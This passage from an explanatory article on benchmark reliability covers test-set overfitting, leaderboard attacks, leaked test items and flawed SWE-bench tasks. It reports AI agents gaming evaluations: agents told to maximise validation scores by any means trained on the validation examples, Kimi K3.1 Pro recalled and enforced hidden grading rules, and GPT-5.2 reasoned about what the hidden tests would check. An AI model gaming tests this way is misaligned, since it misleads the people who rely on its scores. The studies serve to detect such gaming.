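The best remaining explanation is that the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues showed how easily this can happen by making three versions of the new ImageNet test. All the images had correct labels, but the versions differed in how often human annotators had picked the images as examples of their categories. Compared with the original test, models scored an average of 2.1 points higher on the version with the most frequently picked images and 11.8 points lower on the version designed to match the original most closely.

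A drop on a fresh replica therefore does not directly measure score inflation. The study does not rule out inflation either, because, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge, reuse could have raised every model's score by a similar amount without changing the slope of the line.

Kaggle competitions reduce this problem. Kaggle divides a test set in two, shows participants their scores on one part during the competition and uses the other for the final ranking. Since both parts come from the same collection, they should be about equally hard. Dwork and colleagues wrote that comparing scores on the two parts frequently revealed significant overfitting. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues later checked over 100 competitions more systematically in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) report in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that this analysis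 found little evidence of substantial overfitting across a broad range of competitions.

Another reason for the mild results is that competing models make many of the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If they had made their mistakes independently, the figure would have been 62%. For models of similar accuracy, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between their mistakes. In the 500-question example, that correlation would reduce the inflation in the best of 100 models' scores from 4.5 points to 2.8.

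Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 images and still have 95% confidence that every score was within 1 percentage point of the model's true accuracy. The limit is 257,397 models if they ignore the similarity between models, and about four times as many if they account for it. Both figures assume that nobody used earlier scores to choose a model. They suggest that the size of ImageNet's test set did more than similarity to keep scores accurate, and most language model benchmarks are far smaller.

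### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, a co-author of several of these studies, argues in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026) that a benchmark's rankings can stay useful when its scores do not. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied why they drove progress despite their faults.

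The replication studies are the main evidence for this view, but there are also statistical reasons to expect it. When two models take the same test, much of the chance error in their scores is shared. In the 500-question example, each score has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the two scores correlate at 0.8, the standard error of the difference between them is only 1.1 points, so the test measures the gap between the models more precisely than it measures either model. Harder questions also tend to lower every score, which changes the scores more than the ranking. And if all developers tune about equally hard, selection inflates their scores by similar amounts.

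Even on this evidence, a test can rank models with similar scores in the wrong order. The top model on the old ImageNet test came third on the new one, and the fourth-place model came first, although both scored 72.2% on the new test.

The ImageNet result also may not apply to language models. The image classifiers mostly learned from the same fixed set of training images, but developers of language models choose their own training data. Their models may therefore differ in more ways, and test questions can leak into the training data. Three studies from 2026 help show when the reassuring ImageNet result holds.

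### Tuning directly on the test set

The textbook method is to choose a model's settings on a separate validation set and use the test set only for the final score. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) note that many well-known projects tune and report on the same data, often because the official test answers are not public. They measured how this affects the scores.

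The study used two image or signal classification tasks and three language tasks, with eight types of model for each task. The researchers did 30 runs per type on each task and trained 30 versions with random settings in each run, for 36,000 models in all. Within each run, they compared the test scores of the version that did best on the validation set and the version that did best on the test set.

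On CIFAR-10, choosing the model version by its test-set score added between 0.08 and 0.18 points. In nearly half the runs it added nothing, almost always because both selection methods picked the same version. On MRPC, a task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, it added between 1.0 and 1.6 points. Many models lead their nearest rival by less than that, but every model type gained a similar amount, so the ranking barely changed. One neighbouring pair with nearly equal scores swapped places on MRPC, and the CIFAR-10 ranking did not change.

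This is good evidence for Hardt's view as long as all developers choose settings the same way. But in the study, with settings chosen on the validation set, the model DeBERTa-v3-small led MRPC with 86.23%, ahead of RoBERTa-base with 85.96%. With settings chosen on the test set, RoBERTa-base scored 87.13%, so it would have taken first place if its developer alone had tuned that way.

The experiment also leaves out most of the risk from adaptive reuse, because Fregonara and colleagues drew the settings at random and none depended on an earlier score. They measured the inflation from picking the best of 30 similar models. They point out that a search guided by earlier results could overfit more, and that a single search does not capture years of reuse by a research community.

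### Research agents that react to their scores

Bertran, Roth and Wu studied a search that does respond to earlier scores. They gave an AI agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus, eight machine learning tasks, including image classification, language modelling and training a reward model. The agent edited the training code, trained a model, saw its score on a validation set and tried again, for up to several hundred rounds. The researchers also scored the models on data the agent could never access. On all eight tasks, the two scores rose together, with no sign of overfitting.

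Their explanation is that successful strategies in machine learning are short. Only a limited number of strategies can be described in a few words, so an agent that ends up with one of them has in effect chosen from a limited list fixed in advance. To test this, they had a language model compress each successful strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). They gave the prompt to a fresh agent that had the training data but no access to the validation set. The fresh agent matched the original in 38 of 41 cases, counting a shortfall of up to 5% as a match.

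They also reran the search with a stricter version of the Ladder, in which the agent learned only whether each model had beaten its previous best. The agent did at least as well as it had with full scores. This suggests that it had never relied on the fine detail of the scores, which provides most of the opportunity for overfitting.

The one-bit feedback also makes it possible to calculate a guaranteed margin of error. Suppose the agent tests 50 models and improves on its record at most seven times. The first model always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 rounds in about 14 million ways. Allowing for all these possible sequences on a test of 5,000 examples gives a margin of 4.7 points for the final model, compared with 2.4 points for the first. These margins hold with 95% confidence for all seven improvements at once. In the classification tasks, the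 actual gaps between validation scores and scores on unseen data were at most 1.9 points.

Finally, the researchers tried to make the method fail. They gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. Of 102 models, 38 did over 10% better on the validation set than on unseen data. When fresh agents tried to reproduce the results from short prompts, they failed to match all 38, but only 6 of the other 64. A developer could check a suspicious result this way if a fresh agent can repeat the training.

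However, these agents mostly cheated by training on the validation examples, which is much cruder than fitting a model to a series of scores, so the check may be less sensitive to subtler overfitting. Bertran and colleagues also acknowledge that the language model behind the agents may have been trained on some of these public datasets.

### Leaderboards with several criteria

In all these experiments, the developer was trying to improve a single number. Many language model benchmarks report a score for each of several tasks, and users can weight the tasks as they like. Allouah and Duchi argue that this weakens the Ladder's protection, because a model that sets no record overall may still set one under a different weighting.

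Their example has two tasks. Model A gets 10% of the first task wrong and 90% of the second, model B gets 40% of each wrong, and model C gets 90% of the first wrong and 10% of the second. With equal weights, the average error is 50% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C. If the models arrive in that order, C doesn't improve on B's average, so the Ladder would reveal nothing about C. But for a user who cares only about the second task, C is the best model so far by 30 points. A leaderboard that serves this user has to reveal C's score, which the developer can then use to design the next model.

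Adding criteria lengthens the series of models that can each become the best under some weighting. For any fixed number of criteria, the test set need only grow with the logarithm of the number of submissions, as it does for the Ladder. But the required test set size rises exponentially with the number of criteria. Once the number of criteria reaches a certain multiple of the logarithm of the number of submissions, the test set must grow with the square root of the number of submissions, as in the general worst case. Allouah and Duchi call this a phase transition, and it occurs even if the leaderboard shows only which model won. Their proof doesn't specify the constants, so we can't use it to tell whether a benchmark with ten tasks, for example, is past the transition.

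Allouah and Duchi then ran an attack on saved results from four real language model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. The attacker chose two existing models and built thousands of routers, each of which sends every question to one of the two models at random. After seeing the leaderboard's feedback, the attacker combined the most promising routers by majority vote, much as in Blum and Hardt's attack. The budget was 2,048 routers for LiveBench and 32,768 for the others.

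They compared two kinds of feedback. With overall feedback, the attacker saw a score only when a router set a new record for the overall average. With task-level feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. A false winner is a final router that ranks first on the questions used for the leaderboard but not on held-out questions. The score gap is the largest difference, in percentage points, between the best overall score on the leaderboard and the best on held-out questions. The table gives the 90th percentile of this gap over 250 trials.

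| Benchmark | Score gap, task-level feedback | Score gap, overall feedback | False winners, task-level feedback | False winners, overall feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 | 3.9 | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 | 7.2 | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 | 2.0 | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 | 3.5 | 100% | 61% |
| Average | 8.4 | 4.1 | 95% | 49% |

None of the final routers ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial. The attack therefore corrupted the ranking itself, which Hardt's argument relies on. Overall feedback was safer on every benchmark but still produced a false winner about half the time on average. On HELM Capabilities, releasing feedback only after an improvement of at least half a point reduced false winners from 56% to 8% with overall feedback, but only from 93% to 67% with task-level feedback. Higher thresholds can hide real improvements.

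Allouah and Duchi say that this shows a vulnerability, but that nobody yet knows how often ordinary development runs into it. Their attacker submitted thousands of random combinations only to fool the leaderboard, whereas developers mostly submit models they expect to be better. A public leaderboard can also limit the number of entries. But many developers have their own copies of the test and can see every task score as often as they like, and software agents have made long automated searches easy to run. The agents in Bertran and colleagues' study did not overfit, but they were improving one number at a time, so the study does not cover this case.

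### Applying the estimate to a reported score

Suppose a vendor reports 84% on a 500-question benchmark after testing 100 versions of its model, and a rival reports 82.5% after testing one. The vendor's score has a standard error of 1.6 points. If the versions are about equally good and their scores correlate at 0.8, picking the best one inflates the score by about 1.8 points. The corrected estimate is 82.2%, slightly below the rival's score.

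Buyers rarely know how many versions a vendor tested, but the inflation would grow slowly with that number, from 1.1 points for 10 versions to 2.4 points for 1,000. The correlation between versions matters at least as much. With 100 versions, the inflation is 2.6 points if the correlation is 0.6 and 1.3 points if it is 0.9. A buyer who can get two versions' answers to each question can calculate the correlation directly.

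This correction applies only if the vendor picked its best version by overall score. If the vendor combined versions or tuned them on task-by-task results, the inflation could be much larger, and no simple formula gives its size. The buyer then needs new questions, ideally a fresh replica of the test on which many other models have also been tested.

The replica may be harder than the original, so the vendor's model should be compared with the trend for the other models. On Recht and colleagues' line for ImageNet, a model that scores 80% on the old test should score about 68.6% on the new one. A score of 68% would therefore be unremarkable despite the 12-point drop, but 64% would be well outside the sampling error and would suggest that some of the original 80% was specific to the old test. Either adaptive reuse or leaked test questions could cause this.

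## Checking for leaked test items and benchmark-specific training

Leaked test questions are a particular danger for language models because developers collect training text from all over the web, where the benchmarks also appear. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization*, point to GitHub repositories that store benchmark problems next to their official solutions. Popular benchmarks probably have the most copies, because every paper, tutorial and leaderboard that uses one can add another copy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that published test material can also reach a model through fine-tuning sets (the smaller collections used for further training), prompt libraries and retrieval systems.

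Leakage can affect some models more than others, because one developer may filter out a test that another trains on by accident. It is therefore unclear again whether rankings can be trusted, although the ImageNet replicas seemed to have settled that question.

A developer can also prepare a model for a benchmark without using any of its questions, for example by training on thousands of similar ones. Training on the benchmark's own questions and training on similar ones can both inflate the score, but they leave different evidence.

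### Searching the training data

Developers can search their training data for test questions, usually by looking for shared runs of words. *Tmax* (2026), which describes a way to train command-line agents, flags a training task if any run of 13 tokens in it also appears in a benchmark task. None of the Tmax training tasks matched either of the two benchmarks it checked. The highest match rate among the other datasets compared was 0.5%.

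A paraphrased question can pass this search, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work, and so can a question from a dataset derived from the benchmark. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough search, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks with similar meaning. But the comparison left out reference answers and private scoring criteria, so it could not have caught a training task that revealed a hidden grading rule. Neither search covered the web text that the underlying models had already learned from.

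People outside the company rarely have the training data at all. They have to look for signs of leakage in what the model does.

### Completing half a question

One way to check for memorisation is to give a model the beginning of a test question and see whether it writes the rest word for word. Wu and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, and Llama3.1-8B, a general model of similar size from Meta. The table shows the percentage of questions each model completed exactly when given the first 80% or 60% of the text.

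| Benchmark | Qwen, 80% given | Qwen, 60% given | Llama, 80% given | Llama, 60% given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8 | 54.6 | 17.8 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 2.9 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |

AIME 2025 and this edition of LiveMathBench appeared after the Qwen model, so they show how often it can complete questions it has never seen. When given 80% of a question's text, the model completed the rest fairly often, probably because many contest questions end in a stock phrase. It never did so when given only 60%. This makes it very hard to explain without leakage how the model completed more than half of the questions in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

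Given only 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen still reached the correct answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen did so 2.0% of the time and Llama 1.0%.

A low completion rate doesn't rule out a leak, because the model may have trained on a paraphrase or may remember an answer without remembering the exact wording of the question. Even when the rate is high, it doesn't measure how much the leak raised the model's score, since the model might have solved many of the same problems anyway.

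### Continuing into the rest of the test

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a November 2026 preprint, Qin, Xie and colleagues object that giving a model half of a question supplies part of what it is supposed to recall, and their own test supplies none of it. They use base models, which have only been pre-trained and continue whatever text they receive. They give the model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer, where the evaluation software would normally cut it off.

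A base model will often invent further questions in the same format, which is harmless. The researchers count a leak only when the model writes out another question from the same test set that was not in its input. The match must include the full question, all its answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer in one item. They ignore differences in capitalization and spacing but do not accept paraphrases. For HumanEval, a set of 164 Python exercises, the model must reproduce the benchmark's own solution, and a different working program does not count.

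They applied this to four public base models on 20 benchmarks. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96.3% of HumanEval, 85.4% of OpenBookQA (500 elementary science questions), 80.1% of GSM8K and 34.6% of GPQA-Main, the larger set that GPQA Diamond is drawn from. Several of its outputs gave the questions in the order of the test file, and it reproduced a typo, "examble", from one HumanEval exercise. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base wrote out 73.8% of HumanEval, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base 9.1% and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base 6.7%. Neither of the last two produced a complete OpenBookQA or GPQA question.

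This is about as direct as evidence of leakage gets without access to the training data. It doesn't show intent, because a web crawler could have collected a copy of the test file by chance. It also doesn't establish the acceleration in the preprint's title, because Qin and colleagues did not run the test on earlier generations of base models, and two of the four they did test showed very little leakage.

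### How many points the leak was worth

Qin and colleagues then recalculated every score with the leaked questions marked wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. MiMo's average fell from 80.0 to 75.0, while Hy3 and DeepSeek lost only 1.3 and 1.5 points.

Marking every leaked question wrong is too harsh, because it assumes that the model could not have solved any of them unaided. The published figures can instead be used to calculate its accuracy on the questions that did not match. On GSM8K, those questions were 19.9% of the total and produced the entire adjusted score of 17.2%, so ERNIE's accuracy on them was 17.2/19.9, or 86%. The table gives the same calculation for the other three benchmarks with heavy leakage.

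| Benchmark | Leaked (%) | Reported score | Leaked questions marked wrong | Score on the other questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3 | 100 | 3.7 | 100 (6 questions) |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4 | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97 |
| GSM8K | 80.1 | 91.2 | 17.2 | 86 |
| GPQA-Main | 34.6 | 59.2 | 32.8 | 50 |

The clearest sign of inflation is on GPQA-Main. ERNIE answered about 76% of the leaked questions correctly but 50% of the others, and the other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole set. Unless the leaked questions were easier, the leak raised ERNIE's overall score by about 9 points. On OpenBookQA, the same comparison suggests a gain of little more than one point, although nearly all of the test had leaked.

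If we score only the unmatched questions on all 20 benchmarks, ERNIE averages about 84 and stays in first place. This average is too high, since some of the unmatched questions had certainly leaked as well. HumanEval+, for instance, uses the same exercises as HumanEval but has its own reference solutions. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% together with the right reference solution, so the strict rule treats nearly all the rest as clean. ERNIE's average without leakage is therefore probably between 68.6 and 84, a range that includes both first place and last, so only new questions could settle its rank.

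The adjusted scores also contain a smaller error. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can produce the other even if it wasn't in the training data. For each of the four models, between 12.6% and 14.4% of the benchmark was counted as leaked because of such matches. Qin and colleagues warn that these matches are not evidence of leakage but still deduct them, which accounts for about a third of the small losses for DeepSeek and Hy3.

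### Recalling hidden grading rules

The continuation test works better on base models than on finished assistants, which have learned to stop after answering. With agents, researchers can look for knowledge that the model should not have. For example, Terminal-Bench gives an agent command-line tasks and checks the results with tests that the agent cannot see. If the agent refers to a rule that exists only in those tests, it may have been trained on them.

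Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported such a case on 3 November 2026 in *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*, which has not been peer-reviewed. According to Qin and colleagues, Schaeffer and Räuker found that the model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, presented hidden grading rules as part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When they edited a task to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept following the original rule.

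Qin and colleagues repeated the test on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task, using an automatic judge to find hidden rules in the model's reasoning. While solving tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such a rule on 9 of 63 tasks and Kimi K3 on 1. When the researchers began each model's reasoning with a request to list the instructions it had received, the counts rose to 34 of 66 and 6 of 66, respectively.

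Some of these matches could be good guesses. One task asks for a four-part harmonisation in the style of Bach without giving any vocal ranges, and Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the four ranges that the hidden test checks. Music textbooks give standard ranges for these voices, so a model might get them right without having seen the test. A match in a task about radioactivity in food is harder to explain as a guess. The model had a physical reason to make an extra correction but decided against it, on the grounds that its instructions forbade it. The instructions did not forbid it, yet the hidden test accepted the uncorrected result. Guessing also doesn't easily explain why the model kept following rules that the edited tasks contradicted.

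According to news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it probably learned these rules during the later training. Moonshot's own tests gave it 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. If it had failed all nine tasks on which it visibly relied on a hidden rule, its score on those 63 tasks would have been up to 14 points lower. A 14-point drop on the whole benchmark would put it behind GPT-6 Astra, but nobody has measured how many of the nine tasks it would have failed without the rules.

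### Writing the test again

A fresh replica of a benchmark can measure how much scores are inflated if it is as hard as the original. The best-known example for language models is a replica of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned the replica, called GSM1k, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). It has 1,205 new problems.

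Zhang and colleagues took care to match the difficulty, which Recht's team had found hard to do. Human annotators wrote all the problems, without help from a language model, and other annotators solved each one independently. The researchers matched the two sets on the number of steps in the solution and the size of the answer. They then ran three checks:

- They mixed one new problem with four old ones and asked people to find the odd one out. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, when pure guessing would give 20%.
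- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new set was certainly not much harder.
- Two models trained on text from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets. This check is weaker, because models that old can solve few such problems.

Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems. With test sets of this size, a model whose true accuracy is 80% on both would show a difference of more than about 3 points by chance only one time in twenty, so the largest drops were real. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse, whatever their size, while leading models such as GPT-4, Gemini and Claude showed little or no drop. Several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard had large drops. Unlike the ImageNet replica, GSM1k therefore showed some distortion in the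 rankings, mostly between models from developers who had done well on GSM8K by different means.

Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.6. This suggests that memorised questions were part of the cause. Much of the drop could still have other causes, such as training on similar problems, which need not make the exact wording of the test much more likely.

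Models with inflated scores could still do arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model with 25 times as many parameters. The largest Mistral model was the only one in its family whose score didn't drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company would have removed the test questions from only that model's training data. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems of this difficulty even if it has seen the old ones. If so, a leak distorts scores most on questions near the limit of a model's ability, which fits ERNIE's large gain on GPQA and its small gain on OpenBookQA.

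Replica benchmarks take a lot of work to build, and they can also leak. Zhang and colleagues started with 2,108 problems and discarded almost half. To test closed models, they had to send the questions to the companies that run them, so they held back some approved problems in case the rest leaked.

### Altering questions and using newer ones

Changing existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. A program can replace the numbers in an arithmetic problem to generate a new version for every test. If a model solves the original but fails the new version, it may have memorised the answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that such variations cover only a tiny part of the possible problems, so a model that has learned a particular problem's solution method can still pass. A lower score can also mean that the change made the problem harder, so memorisation may not fully explain the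 drops of 13 and 16 points that Qin and colleagues found on MaxxBench, a set of altered coding tasks.

Another option is to test the model on questions published after its training ended, as Wu and colleagues did with LiveMathBench. This rules out memorisation if the stated training cutoff covers all stages of training, including later fine-tuning. But newer questions may differ in difficulty, so a lower score on them measures inflation only if models without leakage have been scored on both tests for comparison.

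The method also fails if the model can search the web during the test. The blog post *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* cites a study in which some models' scores on question-answering benchmarks fell by 15% after the researchers blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosted some of the test data. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of the problem: an agent may get search results that point to the benchmark, open a page with the question or its source passage, or find the answer itself. Only the last always makes the test worthless. Finding the source passage may be what a research agent should do, so an evaluator has to read the search records before deciding what to exclude.

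### Training for the task without the questions

Methods that look for copied text would not catch a developer who trained a model on 100,000 newly written arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" and argue that it confounds both model evaluations and claims about emergent capabilities.

Benchmark-specific training confounds evaluation because one model can outscore another by being better prepared for the test. It can also affect emergence, the apparently sudden appearance of an ability in models above a certain size. A small model may be able to answer questions on a subject but fail a multiple-choice exam because it hasn't learned to reply with a letter. If only larger models can follow the format without practice, the ability seems to appear suddenly with size, even though a little practice would have revealed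 it in the smaller ones.

Training on the test task is different from cheating. Practice on arithmetic problems can make a model better at arithmetic, and customers may want that. It is also too common and too vaguely defined for a ban to work. The proposed remedy is to give every model the same preparation:

1. Take training material for the task that contains none of the test questions. Many benchmarks, including GSM8K, come with a separate training set.
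2. Train every model on it in the same way.
3. Test the models and compare the new scores.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that model A scores 70% on an exam and model B scores 62%. After the same practice, A scores 71% and B scores 72%. A had already gained most of the benefit of practice, so its 8-point lead reflected preparation. If A had stayed 8 points ahead, preparation would have been an unlikely explanation.

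Which pair of scores to use depends on the decision. A company that wants to adapt a base model to its own work will train it anyway, so the scores after practice matter more to it. For someone who will use the model as delivered, the right evidence is its current performance on their own tasks. The remedy also requires training every model in the comparison, which closed models often don't allow. And it doesn't correct for leakage, because a model that has memorised the answers can still reproduce them after the extra practice.

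### How a leaked benchmark misled research on training

Leakage can also lead researchers to the wrong conclusions about how to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely. In 2025, Shao and colleagues replaced these rewards with random ones, which did not depend on whether the answer was correct.

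*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Only 7.7 points of the improvement therefore depended on correct rewards. The same training did little for models in the Llama and OLMo2 families and sometimes made them worse. Even for Qwen, most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025.

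Wu and colleagues list a series of papers that trained Qwen models with very few or no labelled examples, or with the model's own confidence as the reward, and reported large improvements on the same mathematics benchmarks. If random rewards can produce most of the improvement, a large gain for Qwen on MATH-500 is poor evidence that a new kind of reward works. The researchers had relied on one family of models and a few benchmarks, and the problem became visible only when they tried others.

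Wu and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to leakage. Their half-question test had already shown that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500, and they argue that training with random rewards only prompted it to recall those problems. To test this, they wrote a program that generates long arithmetic expressions no model could have seen before. Correct rewards produced steady gains on these expressions, random rewards made training unstable without reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that these results rule out the rival explanation that Qwen is good enough at mathematics to benefit from any training.

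That conclusion is too strong. Long calculations differ from competition problems in more than whether the model has seen them before. Random rewards might strengthen habits that help with competition problems but not with long calculations.

Part of the gain may also have come from the prompt format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model that has not learned to use the chat template, the standard layout that marks who is speaking in a conversation. Wu and colleagues found that it did much worse on MATH-500 with the template than without it. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only returned the model to the level it already reached without the template. Equal practice before testing would remove this kind of difference.

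According to *Checking the Checkers*, Shao and colleagues offered a different explanation, clipping, which limits how far one training step can change the model. With random rewards, clipping can strengthen the model's existing tendencies, and Qwen tended to reason in a code-like style that helps with mathematics. A third group calculated that clipping's effect is too small to matter and found gains in models outside the Qwen family, which suggests that the model's strength explains the gains.

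*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its experiments were free of contamination because its training datasets are not among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math. This does not answer Wu and colleagues' concern that the test questions were in Qwen's web data, where no list of sources would reveal them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) poses a stronger challenge to the leakage explanation. It trained a model from the OLMo-2 family with random rewards on strings of random tokens instead of mathematics problems. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training input contained no real problems to remember, so a prompt alone seems able to bring out useful behaviour that random updates then reinforce.

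The studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules, and *Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open. Leakage of MATH-500 is well established for Qwen, but it is unclear how much of the 21.4 points it explains. Without settling the dispute, researchers who propose a new training signal can train a second copy of the model with random rewards, test both copies on questions newer than the model, and repeat the comparison on another model family. Only the improvement over the random-reward copy is evidence for the new signal.

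## A worked check on coding benchmarks, from SWE-bench Verified to DeepSWE

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of AI coding ability from its release in August 2024 until early 2026. Developers then moved to SWE-bench Pro, and within months some had moved to DeepSWE. The evidence behind these moves shows how hard it can be to tell whether scores reflect real progress, leaked answers or faulty tests.

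### How SWE-bench grades a fix

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses problems that programmers had already solved in 12 open-source Python projects. In such projects, people report a bug or request a feature in an "issue", and a programmer resolves it by proposing a change to the code, called a pull request. The AI model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and it has to write its own change, or patch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests that then decide the result:

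1. Tests that fail on the old code and should pass once someone has fixed the issue.
2. Tests that pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to catch damage elsewhere.

The model is not shown these tests, and it gets credit for a task only if its patch passes all of them. Grading this way takes little effort and is repeatable. But most of the tests came with the original pull requests, and developers wrote them to check one particular fix, not to accept every correct one.

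In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove SWE-bench tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests. According to *RealSWE* (2026), 93 professional Python developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three developers checking each one. The 500 tasks that OpenAI kept became SWE-bench Verified.

Many of those 500 tasks come from the same project. *SWE-Touch* (2026) drew a random sample of 200 from those that three recent models had run to completion, and 101 of the 200 came from Django, a framework for building websites. A model that knew Django's history well would have an advantage on about half the benchmark. The sample includes ten projects, but the formula for counting use gives an effective number of only 3.4. The original fixes are also small, averaging about 13 changed lines.

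### The rise to 80%

Scores rose quickly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from mid-2024, passed about 30 of the 95 tasks examined in METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, passed about 63. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, puts the best models of early 2025 at 40–52% on SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%. (METR's 95-task figures come from Epoch AI's test runs, which tend to give lower scores than developers report for their own models.)

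The best score then rose more slowly, gaining only 6 points in the six months to February 2026. Either the remaining tasks were hard for the models or the tasks were flawed.

### OpenAI's audit of the hard tasks

To find out which, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 tasks:

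- In 49 tasks, the tests insisted on details of the original fix that a correct solution did not need. One task asks a program that draws diagrams of code to include type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the description did not ask for. One pull request in the mathematics project SymPy had fixed three issues. The task describes one of them, but the tests cover all three.
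- The other 7 tasks had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 found difficult, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the 500, which is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362. Tests that reject correct solutions are unlikely to be common among tasks that o3 solved reliably, but tests that accept wrong solutions could well be, and an audit of failures would miss them.

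If no model could pass the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time. Faults like these lower scores rather than inflating them, and they narrow the gaps between the leading models as their scores approach the maximum.

Other estimates of the error rate are lower. Epoch AI put the share of flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified at 5–10%. METR asked the projects' maintainers (the programmers who decide which changes to accept) about patches that had failed the tests, and the maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch in only 1 of 27 issues. METR's figure is compatible with the audit. A test can be unfair even if every patch it has rejected was wrong for other reasons. METR's sample was also small and not random, so the true rate could be close to 20%.

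### Fixes the models had already seen

Some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 such tasks. The tests for one require a new Django parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

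Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. Recalling the solutions to that many tasks could therefore produce half a year of apparent progress at this level. This doesn't prove that the gain came from memory, because earlier models may have passed some of the same tasks.

OpenAI then looked for leakage more widely. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the original fix and the tests, and allowed it 15 turns to get another model to reproduce memorized details of the task. A separate AI judge checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models tested, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced original fixes or exact details of them. Claude quoted a comment from the code of the astronomy project Astropy word for word. Gemini recalled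 a Django issue and its fix from the task's identification number.

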